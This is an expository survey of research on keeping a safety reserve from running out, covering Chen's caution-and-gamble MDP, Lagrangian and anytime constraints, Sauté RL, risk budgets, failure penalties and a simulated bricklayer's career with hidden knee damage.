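Junca, Moreno-Franco and colleagues (2018), in *Optimality of refraction strategies for a constrained dividend problem*, call certain ruin "rather an undesirable conclusion" and limit how fast the company can pay dividends. Under their assumptions, the best policy is to pay at the maximum rate when the reserve is above a threshold and pay nothing when it is below. If the maximum rate is lower than the reserve's average growth, the reserve can outgrow the payouts, so ruin is no longer certain.

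They also require

E[e^(−qτ)] ≤ K

where τ is the time of ruin, q is the discount rate and K is a chosen limit between 0 and 1. The quantity e^(−qτ) is close to 1 if ruin comes soon, close to 0 if it comes late, and 0 if it never comes. A low K therefore forces the company to give up some dividends in exchange for a longer life. (This limits an average, unlike a hard budget, which applies in every run.)

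### Chen's model of caution and gambling

The payout barrier tells a company what to do with a large reserve. Yujiao Chen's June 2026 paper, which supplied the gamble with a mean gain of 5.1 units described earlier, asks what to do with a small one. In Chen's MDP, the state S is the level of the reserve, and the agent chooses between two actions. The safe action changes the reserve by a fixed amount s. The gamble adds w with probability p and otherwise removes l. The reward is the change in the reserve, and the Bellman equation is

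V(S) = max { s + γ · V(S + s), p · [w + γ · V(S + w)] + (1 − p) · [−l + γ · V(S − l)] }

If the reserve S falls to 0 or below, the process ends and the agent incurs a penalty C, so V(S) = −C. The agent maximises the expected discounted total, so it has no aversion to risk in itself.

Chen solved this equation numerically for 495 combinations of settings. The two main cases both use γ = 0.95.

| | Growth case | Decline case |
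|---|---|---|
| Safe action | gains 1 | loses 16 |
| Gamble | gains 24 (65%) or loses 30 (35%) | gains 30 (40%) or loses 50 (60%) |
| Average result of the gamble | gains 5.1 | loses 18 |
| Penalty for failure | 100 | 100,000 |
| Better action over one step | gamble | safe |
| Best action nearest failure | safe at levels 1 to 30 | gamble at levels 1 to 16 |

In the growth case, losing a gamble ends the process if the reserve is at 30 or below. From level 20, eleven safe steps take the reserve to 31, where the agent can lose once and still carry on. The agent therefore takes safe steps until it reaches 31, giving up 4.1 units per step on average, and then starts gambling.

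In the decline case, both actions lose on average, so failure is certain under every policy. At level 16 or below, the safe action causes failure on the next step, while the gamble has a 40% chance of taking the reserve to 31 or more, which postpones failure. Postponing a penalty of 100,000 by one step at γ = 0.95 is worth 5,000, far more than the extra 2 units the gamble loses on average. Further from failure, the agent chooses the safe action. Chen calls the late gamble a "hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football, and found it at the levels nearest failure in all 69 decline configurations.

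Both results also depend on the penalty for failure. If failure in the growth case only ended the rewards, as it does in the ten-unit example, gambling at once from level 15 would be worth more than taking sixteen safe steps to level 31, because discounting reduces rewards sixteen steps away to 44% of their weight. In the decline case, failure without a penalty would benefit the agent by ending its losses, so at level 16 or below it would take the safe action and fail immediately.

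### How much more a loss matters than a gain

Chen compares these patterns with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's psychological account of how people choose under risk. In this theory, people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. They also weigh losses about 2.25 times as heavily as equal gains. Chen shows that similar patterns can be optimal for an agent without any of these preferences, but doesn't claim to explain human behaviour.

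The paper's measure of loss sensitivity divides the value that a lost gamble removes by the value that a won gamble adds:

L(S) = [V(S) − V(S − l)] / [V(S + w) − V(S)]

In growth cases this ratio settles at a constant as the reserve becomes large:

L = (z^(−r) − 1) / (1 − z)

where r = l/w, and z is the number between 0 and 1 that solves

γ · [p · z + (1 − p) · z^(−r)] = 1

The agent always gambles when it is far from failure. In the main growth case, the value of its position, V(S), approaches 5.1/(1 − 0.95), or 102, the value of gambling forever with no danger of failure. The gap between V(S) and 102 shrinks exponentially as the reserve grows. Each win multiplies the gap by z, about 0.60, which narrows it by 40%. Each loss multiplies it by z^(−r), about 1.89, which widens it by 89%. The increase from a loss is therefore about 2.23 times the decrease from a win.

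This exponential is closely related to Lundberg's. If γ = 1 and the gamble wins or loses 1 unit, the equation gives z = (1 − p)/p, the same factor by which each extra unit of reserve multiplies the ruin probability of the simple reserve.

The formula matches Chen's 343 numerical solutions for growth cases with a median error of 0.14%. Most of the effect comes from the possibility of failure rather than from losses being larger than gains. With p = 0.65 and γ = 0.95, the ratio is still 2.14 when wins and losses are the same size. It rises with p, from 1.55 at p = 0.55 to 4.34 at p = 0.8. Multiplying both payoffs by the same number doesn't change the ratio.

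The constant is a limited guide to behaviour because it describes an agent far from failure, where the agent gambles anyway. At level 1,000 in the main growth case, winning or losing one gamble changes the value of later rewards by less than a millionth of a unit. The ratio of those two changes is 2.23, but both are too small to affect the choice. The formula also omits the penalty C, which helps determine where the agent stops gambling.

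### How far the results extend

Chen also used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state from experience, to test whether an agent could learn these values without knowing the probabilities. After 500,000 episodes, the learned values had a correlation of 0.98 with the exact ones in the growth case and 1.00 in the decline case, and the zones of caution and gambling appeared. But the agent had favourable conditions. It started each episode at a random level, took a random action half of the time and could fail as often as necessary, so an agent with only one reserve to lose can't learn this way.

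Random disturbances made little difference. Chen added noise, including heavy-tailed noise, with a standard deviation of up to half the size of a loss. The loss-sensitivity constant changed by at most 9.6%, and the zones near failure stayed the same.

Chen acknowledges that the model has only one reserve, two actions and one failure boundary. With two reserves, saving one may use up the other, as when a company protects its cash by neglecting its machines. With more than two actions, the agent could choose the size of its gamble. In the growth case, a half-sized gamble would lose at most 15, so an agent at level 16 could survive a loss and might not need to wait until level 31 to gamble.

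### When a low reserve calls for caution

A smaller example, without discounting or penalties, isolates the effect of the odds. Suppose someone has a reserve of 10 and will be permanently safe if it reaches 20 before it reaches 0. He can bet 1 unit at a time or all 10 at once, and his chance of winning a bet is the same whatever its size.

| Chance of winning each bet | Reaches 20 with bets of 1 | Reaches 20 with one bet of 10 |
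|---|---|---|
| 55% | 88% | 55% |
| 45% | 12% | 45% |

How a gambler should bet when his reserve is low depends on his odds. If he has a 55% chance of winning each bet, he should be careful and bet small, so that the favourable odds have time to take effect. If his chance is only 45%, one large bet is much better, because the unfavourable odds would wear his reserve down over a series of small ones.

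Caution is therefore worthwhile only if the careful action preserves or rebuilds the reserve. In the ten-unit example, holding does this at level 4 but not at level 3. Even when recovery is possible, it may take too long to be worthwhile, as in the growth case without a penalty.

The decision-maker also needs to know which odds he faces. Gambling at 55% lowers his chance of safety by 33 percentage points, as does playing carefully at 45%. If he considers the two odds equally likely and must commit to one strategy at the start, his chance is 50% with either. If he can change strategy later, it is better to start with small bets, because their results give him some evidence about the odds while he still has most of his reserve.

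## How can a constraint limit cumulative loss?

A constraint protects a safety reserve if it limits cumulative loss at every moment of every run, and if the decision-maker knows how much of the limit is left. The most common constraint limits only the average loss over many runs, so the reserve can still run out in some of them.

### Rewards, costs and a budget

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a second running total. Each action brings a reward r and a cost c, such as the amount of reserve it uses up. The problem is to

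maximise E[ Σ γ^t · r(s_t, a_t) ] subject to E[ Σ γ_c^t · c(s_t, a_t) ] ≤ d

E is the average over the runs that a policy can produce, Σ sums over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and d is the budget. Costs have their own discount factor, γ_c, which can be 1 if every run ends after a fixed number of steps. In the ten-unit example, the natural cost is the fall in the reserve, and the natural budget is the buffer of 6 units.

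The Lagrangian method turns this problem into a series of ordinary MDPs by putting a price λ (lambda) on cost:

L(π, λ) = expected reward − λ · (expected cost − d)

Here π (pi) is the policy. The method looks for the policy with the highest L when λ is set, for each policy, to the value of zero or more that makes L lowest. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising λ lowers its L without limit, so it can't be the best. If a policy stays under the budget, L is lowest when λ is zero, and only the reward counts.

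A program usually has to search for the right price. It starts with some λ and finds a good policy for an MDP whose reward is r − λ · c. Then it runs that policy, measures the average cost and updates the price:

new λ = max { 0, old λ + η · (measured cost − d) }

The small positive number η (eta) sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls when the policy stays below it. The program repeats these steps until the weight and the policy stabilise.

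They may never do so. Suppose each run of the ten-unit example lasts ten steps without discounting, the budget is 6, the Lagrange multiplier starts at 0.5, and η = 0.1.

| Round | Price per unit | Best policy at that price | Units used | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | always draw | 10 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | always draw | 10 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.3 | always hold | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.7 | always draw | 10 | 1.1 |
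| 5 | 1.1 | always hold | 0 | 0.5 |

Round 6 repeats round 1. The average over the five rounds is exactly 6 units, but the system fails in three of them and leaves the buffer untouched in the other two. Drawing six times and then holding is not the single best policy at any penalty, because each draw gains exactly 1 unit of reward. A smaller η would make the penalty swing less, but about 60% of rounds would still end in failure.

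### Two ways to meet the budget and still run out

The constrained MDP itself permits this outcome. Suppose a policy chooses at random, at the start of each run, whether to draw at every step (with probability 60%) or hold at every step. On average, it uses 6 units and earns 26. Drawing six times and holding four times also uses 6 units and earns 26. The two policies are therefore equally good under the constrained MDP, although the first fails in 60% of runs and the second never fails.

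A limit on expected cumulative loss can still let individual runs exhaust the reserve if losses vary enough between runs. For example, a policy that loses 0 in half of its runs and 20 in the other half meets a limit of 10, but it exhausts a reserve of 15 in half of its runs.

*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) includes a task called "Point Goal", in which a simulated robot drives to a goal next to an unsafe area and incurs a cost for each step it spends inside that area. The limit was 20 per run. A program trained with the Lagrangian method met it on average, with a mean cost of 19.2, but at least one run in ten had a cost of 52 or more. A program trained without a constraint averaged 16.2, already within the limit, so the constraint gave the robot almost no incentive to avoid the area.

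A policy can meet a limit on discounted loss and still exhaust the reserve. If it loses 0.1 units at every step and the discount factor γ_c is 0.99, its discounted total is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. It would always meet a limit of 10, but it would exhaust a reserve of 50 after 500 steps. A loss at step 500 counts for less than 0.7% of its size, so a policy whose only loss was 1,500 units at that step would also meet the limit.

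With a discount factor of 0.99, a discounted budget behaves like a reserve that grows back by about 1% at every step. Using 0.1 from a budget of 10 leaves 9.9, and dividing by 0.99 brings it back to 10 for the next step. Discounting losses therefore makes sense only if the real reserve recovers at that rate, so it doesn't suit a reserve like a bricklayer's cartilage.

### Limiting the total at every moment

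McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study a stricter requirement. An anytime constraint with budget B requires that

P( c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k from 1 to H ) = 1

where H is the number of steps in a run. The running total must stay within the budget after every step, in every run that has any chance of happening.

Their main example is a car's fuel. The cost of a road is the fuel it takes, the budget is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling is a negative cost. Suppose the tank holds 50 litres. A trip that uses 30 litres, refuels 30 and uses another 30 has running totals of 30, 0 and 30, so the constraint allows it. If the filling station comes after the second stretch of road, the totals are 30, 60 and 30. The final total is the same, but the car runs out of fuel on the way. A limit on only the final total would still allow this trip. The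 two kinds of limit are equivalent if costs are never negative.

Negative costs can bring the total below 0. If a driver refuelled when the tank was already full, for example, this would mean that the car carried more fuel than the tank can hold. A second anytime constraint keeps the total at 0 or above.

Under an anytime constraint, a good policy must account for the cost so far. Suppose the budget is 1 and a run has two steps. The first step has a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, one action gives a reward of 100 at a cost of 1, and the other has no reward or cost. An agent that remembers the first cost takes the reward whenever that cost was 0, and earns 50 on average. An agent that doesn't remember it must always choose the zero-cost action, so it earns nothing. McMahan and Zhu prove that this gap can be arbitrarily large even with one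 state, two actions and two steps.

The agent needs to remember only the sum of its past costs, so McMahan and Zhu add this sum to the state. Adding the remaining budget would have the same effect. They begin with the starting state and a total of 0. At each step, they allow an action only if every cost it might bring would keep the total within B. They then list all the pairs of state and total that could follow, and repeat this until the last step. The result is an unconstrained MDP, so the Bellman equation applies. Randomness no longer helps, because for every randomised policy there is a deterministic one that earns at least as much and costs no more.

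The rule for allowing actions looks only one step ahead, so it can lead the agent to a pair from which every action would break the budget. Planning backwards from the last step solves this by giving such traps a value of minus infinity. (If some action is free in every state, there are no traps.)

The budget still has to be the right size. In the ten-unit example, a budget of 9 keeps the reserve above 0. Over 20 steps, one of the best policies draws six times, holds at level 4 and then draws three more times at the end, because the constraint doesn't apply after step 20. The reserve finishes at 1, and the system will fail on the next step. A budget of 6, the size of the buffer, keeps the reserve from falling below 4.

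### Why exact planning can take too long

McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best policy under an anytime constraint is NP-complete in general, even with one state, two actions and costs that are known whole numbers. No known algorithm solves every such problem in a reasonable time as the problems grow.

The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which a hiker must choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. At each step the agent takes or leaves one item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the cost. Fifty items allow about 10¹⁵ combinations. With two constraints, it is NP-hard even to find a policy that meets both, whatever its reward.

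Many practical problems are much easier than this. The time required depends mainly on how many different totals the agent could reach. The ten-unit example has at most eleven, and if losses are non-negative whole numbers, a limit of 1,000 allows at most 1,001. The problem is harder when losses are so precise that almost every combination gives a different total. Fifteen steps with two actions can then produce 32,768 totals, and the exact method took about a minute on a problem of this size.

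Rounding reduces the number of possible totals. If a run has H steps and the planner rounds each cost down to a multiple of ε/H, the true total is at most ε above the rounded one. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the budget, but it may exceed the budget by up to ε. A planner that must never exceed a budget of B can use the same method with a budget of B − ε. This usually reduces earnings only slightly, but the reduction can be large. For example, if the only valuable action costs exactly 10, lowering the budget from 10 to 9.99 rules it out.

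McMahan and Zhu tested the rounding method on random take-or-leave problems. When allowed to exceed the budget by 10%, it took at most about 2 seconds for 100 steps. Each item in these timing tests used at most 1 unit of a budget of 100, so no policy could exceed the budget. The tests therefore measure computing time but provide little evidence about tight budgets. In separate tests with budgets of 0.1 and 10, the version that might exceed the budget and the version that never does earned similar amounts, even in the worst of ten trials.

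### Learning with the remaining budget in the state

Robots have too many states for a planner to list every pair of state and total. Sauté RL, short for "safety augmented", lets a learning program handle the remaining budget as one more number in its state. The number starts at z₀ = d and changes by

z_{t+1} = (z_t − c_t) / γ_c

The program earns its usual reward while z is zero or above, and receives a fixed penalty n at every step once z is negative. In theory, if n is infinite and some policy can always stay within the budget, the best policy exceeds the budget with probability zero. In practice, n has to be finite. Sootla and colleagues set γ_c to 1 in all their experiments with the method, which avoids the problem with discounted budgets.

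The method requires costs that are never negative, so it doesn't cover refuelling. If the reserve could refill, z might rise above zero again after the system had failed, and the penalty would stop. The program must also observe each cost as it occurs, which is often impossible when damage is hidden, as the next section explains.

The table compares the method with several alternatives on Point Goal, with a cost limit of 20, and on "Reacher", with a limit of 10, in which a robot arm must avoid an unsafe region. "PID" refines the Lagrangian method, whose penalty builds up from past costs above the limit, by also adjusting the penalty for the current excess and for how fast the cost is changing. CPO, or constrained policy optimisation, applies the limit on average cost to each policy update.

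| Method | Reacher: average cost | Reacher: 99% of runs cost at most | Point Goal: average cost | Point Goal: 99% of runs cost at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 18.2 | 19.4 | 16.2 | 55.1 |
| Lagrangian | 6.4 | 14.9 | 19.2 | 55.1 |
| Lagrangian with PID | 5.7 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 59.8 |
| CPO | 10.0 | 13.2 | 17.9 | 58.0 |
| Limit on the worst 1% of runs | 7.8 | 17.4 | 0.9 | 33.0 |
| Sauté RL | 4.5 | 9.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

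Every method with a constraint met the limit on average, but only Sauté RL met it in 99% of runs. Its average reward in Point Goal was slightly lower, at 2.77 compared with 2.96 for the Lagrangian method. Its average loss was 0.19, so if at least 99% of runs had no loss, the rest must have averaged at least 19, and some probably exceeded 20. These figures come from data collected during training, and the method doesn't guarantee safety while the program is still learning. Learning without ever exceeding the budget is also an open problem for McMahan and Zhu's approach.

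Sootla and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered. On a task that involved balancing a double pendulum, they kept the penalty but removed the remaining budget from the state. The program became too cautious, leaving much of the budget unspent and earning less reward, as McMahan and Zhu's theory predicts for an agent with no record of how much it has spent. Removing the remaining budget did little harm on a simpler pendulum task, where every run started from nearly the same position and so used up the budget in much the same way.

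The size of the penalty, n, had a modest effect. In the double pendulum task, the reward was between 0 and 1 per step and the budget was 40. With n = 0, where rewards stop once the budget is used up, 95% of runs still used less than 39.7 of it. The average reward per run rose from 75 at n = 0 to 84 at n = 1,000, then fell to 76 at n = 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute the decline to numerical problems caused by very large penalties.

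Having the budget in the state also makes a policy easier to reuse. Sootla and colleagues trained a single policy with random budgets between 5 and 100, and it learned to stay within budgets of both 40 and 80. Policies trained only on a budget of 60 sometimes exceeded those budgets.

### Shortening the horizon after each violation

In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) convert the cost c of each step into a "continuation probability" instead of keeping a running total.

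α = e^(−βc)

where β (beta) sets how strongly a violation counts. The program multiplies both the reward for that step and the discount factor by α. With β = 0.2, a cost of 1 gives α ≈ 0.82. The step then earns 82% of its reward, and if γ is 0.99, later rewards are discounted by 0.81 for that step.

Ordinary discounting acts like a constant risk of "death" at every step, but in this method the risk rises with each violation. The method can also require a minimum chance of surviving until a random stopping time.

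This approach suits limits that apply separately at each moment, such as the force on a walking robot's feet. It suits a safety reserve less well, because each unit of loss has the same effect however much of the reserve remains. Milosevic and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that total loss stays within a budget, and that it can't exactly reproduce the effect of a remaining budget unless the state includes the loss accumulated so far.

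In the first counterexample, β is 0.1 and all losses occur at the start of a run. A policy that loses 10 in every run has a survival probability of e⁻¹, or 37%. A policy that loses 0 in half its runs and 20 in the other half has an average survival probability of 57%. If rewards are otherwise equal, the method ranks the second policy higher, even though it exhausts a reserve of 15 in half its runs and the first policy never does.

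Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on simulated people learning to walk, with limits on speed, joint torque, ground force and the number of active muscles. Their most complex model had 90 muscles. With the new method, its match to human walking peaked at 62.9% after 21 million training steps. An existing method that adjusts the weight on effort during training peaked at 64.6%, but only after 90 million steps. Each peak comes from three training runs, and the researchers call the score a coarse indicator, so the difference in speed is uncertain. The new method's training curves were clearly smoother. In a simpler walking test, Lagrangian methods with PID also oscillated more than the new method, even after tuning.

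Safety Gymnasium, a set of robot tasks, tests cumulative cost more directly, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. Milosevic and colleagues built two versions of their method, one on MPO and one on SAC, both standard learning algorithms. The table gives the average cost for four of the eight tasks after a million steps, with the average reward in brackets.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | CarButton | PointGoal |
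|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision horizons (MPO) | 1.3 (829) | 1.6 (2,021) | 303 (15.5) | 59.6 (15.6) |
| Decision horizons (SAC) | 0.4 (2,779) | 0.2 (2,608) | 311 (0.1) | 57.6 (25.6) |
| CPO | 20.0 (1,522) | 18.2 (1,163) | 41.0 (−0.8) | 32.8 (8.2) |
| Lagrangian with PID (MPO) | 33.7 (543) | 47.9 (2,498) | 61.8 (0.5) | 29.5 (12.9) |
| MPO without a constraint | 254 (1,136) | 979 (8,654) | 250 (26.0) | 56.5 (28.0) |

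In Ant and HalfCheetah, where simulated animals must run without going too fast, the SAC version had almost no cumulative loss and collected more reward than the other constrained methods. In CarButton, where a car must reach a series of buttons while avoiding hazards, both versions had a cumulative loss about twelve times the limit, which was higher than the unconstrained program's.

The theory offers a partial explanation. If the accumulated cost at the random stopping time has an exponential distribution with mean τ, the survival probability is 1/(1 + βτ), so a limit on the average cost is also a limit on the survival probability, and vice versa. With β = 0.1, for example, an average cost of at most 25 means a survival probability of at least about 29%. Costs in Ant and HalfCheetah came closest to an exponential distribution, while those in CarButton clearly did not follow one. The evidence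 from PointGoal was unclear, though the SAC version reduced the average cost there to 23.3 after three million steps.

Milosevic and colleagues didn't include Sauté RL in these tests, so they don't compare the two methods directly. In theory, Sauté RL is better suited to a reserve that actions use up, because its policy can change as the budget runs low.

### Spending a budget of risk

A budget can also limit the chance of failure. The union bound states that the probability of failing at any of T steps is at most the sum of the probabilities for the separate steps:

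P(failure within T steps) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T

A limit of 1% on total risk over 1,000 steps permits 0.001% per step if every step gets the same share. Unlike separate limits on each step, a limit on the total accounts for how small risks add up. The 0.001% figure is only slightly too strict, since the exact limit for equal risks is 0.001005%.

Equal shares can leave much of the risk budget unused. Suppose ten of an aircraft's 1,000 steps are landings, each with an unavoidable risk of 0.05%, and the other 990 carry a risk of 0.0001% each. The total is about 0.6%, which is within the 1% budget. An equal split would still forbid every landing, because each landing's risk is 50 times the permitted share.

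When the agent can choose how much risk to take at each step, it should take more where risk gains more. Suppose taking a risk of ε gains √ε at one step and 3√ε at another. Dividing a total risk of 1% equally between them gains about 0.28, while the best division, 0.1% at the first and 0.9% at the second, gains about 0.32. At the best division, a little more risk would gain the same amount at either step, and this gain per unit of risk is the Lagrange multiplier for the limit on total risk.

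The agent can track a risk budget like a fuel budget, by subtracting the risk of each step and including the remaining budget in the state. If it takes less risk at one step, it can take more later, but surviving a dangerous step doesn't restore the budget that step used. If the chance of failure rises as the reserve falls, drawing on the reserve early may use little of the risk budget at first but make every later step use more of it.

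An agent can also misjudge its total risk by assuming the wrong policy for later steps. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the probability of failure shouldn't be discounted, and give an example in which a simple check on it never converges. An agent stands on the left of two squares, with failure further left and the goal further right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction with probability 0.3. From the right-hand square it has only one action, which reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns it to the left-hand square. Every step carries a penalty of 1, so the agent prefers short runs, and going left ends them sooner. The total chance of failure must not exceed 85%.

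| Policy on the left-hand square | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Always go right | 59% |
| Go left once, then always right | 82% |
| Always go left | 89% |

An agent that currently always goes right calculates that going left now would carry a risk of 82%, which is allowed. It prefers to go left, so it changes its policy to always going left. It then finds that the risk is 89%, which is not allowed, so it changes back and repeats the cycle forever. The self-torturer makes a similar mistake when he takes one more step on the assumption that he could stop afterwards.

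Lee and colleagues solve the problem in this example by keeping the results of earlier checks. Once going left has failed a check, it remains forbidden, and the agent settles on going right. But a learning program's early estimates can be badly wrong, and a mistaken ban would be permanent. Their full algorithm therefore starts with the risk over one step, which doesn't depend on the later policy, and gradually extends the horizon. The algorithm is cautious in that it may overestimate the risk.

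### Making failure expensive

A designer can penalise failure instead of imposing a constraint, and let the decision-maker weigh the penalty against the rewards. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, studies when such a penalty is enough to prevent failure in a two-player game. One player takes value from the other, as when a powerful state demands tribute from a weaker one. The weaker player can't leave but chooses how much effort to make. If the stronger player takes too much, the system moves outside a set of states called the "viability set" and fails permanently.

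Kirk adds a penalty M to the stronger player's payoff whenever the system leaves this set. The main theorem states that there is a finite level of M above which the system never leaves the set in any stationary equilibrium. (In a stationary equilibrium, each player acts on the current state alone and neither could do better by changing strategy.)

The theorem assumes that in every state of the viability set, the stronger player has an action that is certain to keep the system in the set. It also assumes that any action without this certainty has at least a fixed probability p* > 0 of taking the system out of the set.

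Suppose payoffs in each period lie between −u and u. In the period when it is taken, a risky action is worth at most u − M · p*, while a safe action is worth at least −u. The safe action is better if

M > 2u / p*

With u = 1, the penalty must exceed 200 if p* is 1%, and 200,000 if p* is 0.001%. As p* approaches zero, the required penalty grows without limit.

This calculation considers only one period, although a risky action may also lead to better rewards later. Comparing it with a policy of always acting safely gives a penalty that is certain to be large enough:

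M > 2u / ((1 − γ) · p*)

When p* is 1% and γ is 0.99, this is 20,000 instead of 200. Kirk's conclusion that a finite penalty exists still holds, but the penalty may need to be much larger than the proof suggests.

A finite penalty can fail if the exit probability has no lower bound. Suppose an agent can choose any risk of failure ε at each step, earning a reward of √ε for that step, and failure carries a total penalty of 100. Its best choice is a risk of 0.0025% per step, which gives a 92% probability of failure within 100,000 steps. A larger finite penalty would reduce the risk it chooses, but never to zero.

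The lower bound isn't always necessary. If a risk of ε gained only 5ε, any penalty above 5 would deter the agent, however small ε was. A finite penalty fails when very small risks bring disproportionately large gains. This can't happen with finitely many states and actions, because there is a smallest exit probability above zero. In the ten-unit example, the only unsafe action at levels 4 to 10 is drawing at level 4, and its exit probability is 1. The lower bound is harder to meet if the decision-maker can vary an action continuously and chance affects the result, as when a fishing fleet chooses the size of its catch.

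Kirk also writes that risking collapse is irrational whenever a safe action exists and failure destroys future gains. Without a sufficient penalty, this is not always true. In the ten-unit example at γ = 0.7, holding at level 4 is safe, but the best policy is to run the system to failure.

Kirk's penalty applies as soon as the system leaves the viability set, so the designer has to know where that set ends. A designer who can observe only the failure needs a larger penalty to make up for the delay between leaving the set and failing, as in Thomas and colleagues' formula.

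## What do learning agents do when damage builds up slowly?

Learning agents often fail to protect a reserve that runs down slowly, even when their objective gives full weight to the distant future. Most of the budget methods in the previous section assume that the program can observe each loss as it happens, but the program that plans a bricklayer's career in Maass and Janzen's simulation can't observe the damage to his knees.

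### A career with hidden damage

The career runs from age 16 to 65 in 49 one-year steps. Each year the program divides the bricklayer's time among seven activities, such as laying blocks, mixing mortar and coordinating other workers, and sets how hard he works at each. Block laying pays best and does the most damage.

Two hidden quantities describe his knees. Joint damage starts at 0 and reduces his output once it passes 0.3. The condition of the meniscus, a pad of cartilage that cushions the knee, starts at 1 and can only fall. Below 0.6, the meniscus wears faster as its condition worsens. At 0.5, for example, it wears 30% faster than a healthy one under the same load.

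The program receives only a signal modelled on sensitivity to pain. The signal is 1.0 for an undamaged joint, about 1.3 when damage reaches 0.3 and about 2.5 at 0.75, so it gives little warning early on.

Even without an injury, the bricklayer loses his job and his career ends if block laying takes up less than 15% of his time on average over five years. The program has to discover this rule by breaking it, and its state doesn't include how he divided his time in earlier years.

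Maass and Janzen check whether the bricklayer works until 65 under each program and, if so, whether the program does as well as the best policy that dynamic programming can find with full access to the hidden damage, which the program lacks. A single total reward would not separate these two results, because it could be low either when a career stops early or when a full career is badly planned.

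| Method | Average age at end of career | Final condition of meniscus |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning | 27.8 | not comparable |
| Learning from longer simulated careers | 24.7 | not comparable |
| Same, with the division of time fixed | 65 | 0.52 in 8 of 10 training runs |
| Dynamic programming | 65 | 0.79 |

The first two methods have no comparable figure for the meniscus because a man who stops work at 28 has had little time to damage it.

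### Why the careers ended early

The standard learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. Such methods try out the current policy, then make the actions that led to better results more likely. Maass and Janzen trained the learner 20 times with different random seeds and tested it on 2,000 careers.

Every one of those careers ended because of the 15% rule. Joint damage had reached only 0.16, too low to reduce the bricklayer's output, so the program had not worn out its safety reserve. Short-sightedness doesn't explain the early exits either, since a program that maximised only the current year's reward would spend all its time on block laying and never break the rule.

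Hidden information probably contributed, because two bricklayers can look identical to the program even when one is about to lose his job. The program's state therefore isn't Markov. Adding the pain signal made no clear difference. An equal split among seven activities would also give block laying only 14.3% of the time, just under the limit. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the program still never completed a career when the limit was 10%.

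Maass and Janzen next trained the program on simulated careers that continued after it broke the rule, with a penalty of 1 for each year in which it did too little block laying. When they tested it under the real rule, careers ended about three years earlier than before. In 10 of the 20 training runs, careers ended at 21, the first age at which the rule could apply.

According to the paper, the penalty outweighs the advantage of block laying and drives its share to zero. This explanation is hard to follow, because the penalty is for too little block laying and should push the share up. The penalty may have been the same at a share of 1% as at 14%, so a program far below the limit would have had little indication that it should do more.

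The problem went away when the program could choose only how hard the bricklayer worked, while his time followed the split that dynamic programming had found. All ten training runs then produced full careers, but the fixed split always satisfied the 15% rule, so the program could not break the rule. The restriction worked just as well without the longer practice careers.

### Working too hard at the start

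Without the 15% rule, the program could wear out the knees. In 8 of 10 training runs, it learned to work at full effort from the first year and gradually cut back to 22% by age 60. The meniscus ended at 0.52. Under dynamic programming, the bricklayer worked at about 20% effort from the start, and the meniscus ended at 0.79.

Full effort early in the career pushes the meniscus below 0.6, after which it wears faster and can't recover. Maass and Janzen found that without this acceleration, the two approaches left the meniscus in a similar condition.

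The two remaining training runs ended at 0.64 and 0.825. The second is higher than the dynamic-programming result, which shows a weakness in the comparison. The paper uses the final condition of the meniscus as a stand-in for total reward, but a bricklayer who made no effort would keep his meniscus intact and earn no reward. The gap between 0.52 and 0.79 shows that the learner used up more of the reserve, but not how much reward it lost by doing so.

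### Commitment at the first update

After about 1% of their training, all eight programs that wore out the meniscus had already reached full effort in the first year of the career. Maass and Janzen therefore suggest that the program settles on hard work before it has learned anything about the long term. They support this with a formula for a simpler problem.

In this problem, damage D starts at 0. At each step, the agent chooses low effort e_L or high effort e_H. For effort e, it earns a reward of e^β · (1 − D)², and damage increases by κ · e. The constant β gives extra effort diminishing returns, and κ sets how fast damage builds up. Before training, the agent chooses high and low effort equally often.

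The first update will, on average, favour high effort at the start if its immediate advantage is larger than the later rewards it destroys. This is certain when the number of steps is no greater than the critical horizon

H* = 1 + (e_H^β − e_L^β) / (2 · κ · ē · (e_H − e_L))

where ē is the average of e_H^β and e_L^β. The top of the fraction is the extra reward from high effort now. The bottom is the most that the extra damage can cost, on average, at any one later step. With Maass and Janzen's figures for the bricklayer, high effort gains about 0.82 now and costs at most 0.084 per later step, so H* is about 11. (Their figure for κ omits a factor of 0.355 that appears in their own formula for the load on the knee. Including it would raise H* to about 29.)

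With the same figures, constant high effort earns 4.9 over ten steps and constant low effort earns 1.6, so the formula does not show that favouring high effort is a mistake. Over 49 steps low effort earns more, 6.7 against 5.0, but the formula's guarantee about the first update no longer holds. The formula also covers only the average direction of that update, and the simpler problem leaves out the meniscus and the choice between activities.

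The full simulation gives more direct evidence. Maass and Janzen trained the program on careers of 13, 20, 30 and 49 years and tested every version on the full 49. At all four training lengths, the meniscus most often ended at about 0.52. Training on longer careers therefore didn't teach the program to protect the knee.

The researchers also tested whether it would help to start the untrained program with its effort at about 20%. They decided beforehand to treat their account as confirmed if at least six of ten training runs escaped the usual pattern, and as refuted if three or fewer did. Four runs escaped, compared with two before the change, a difference that could easily be chance.

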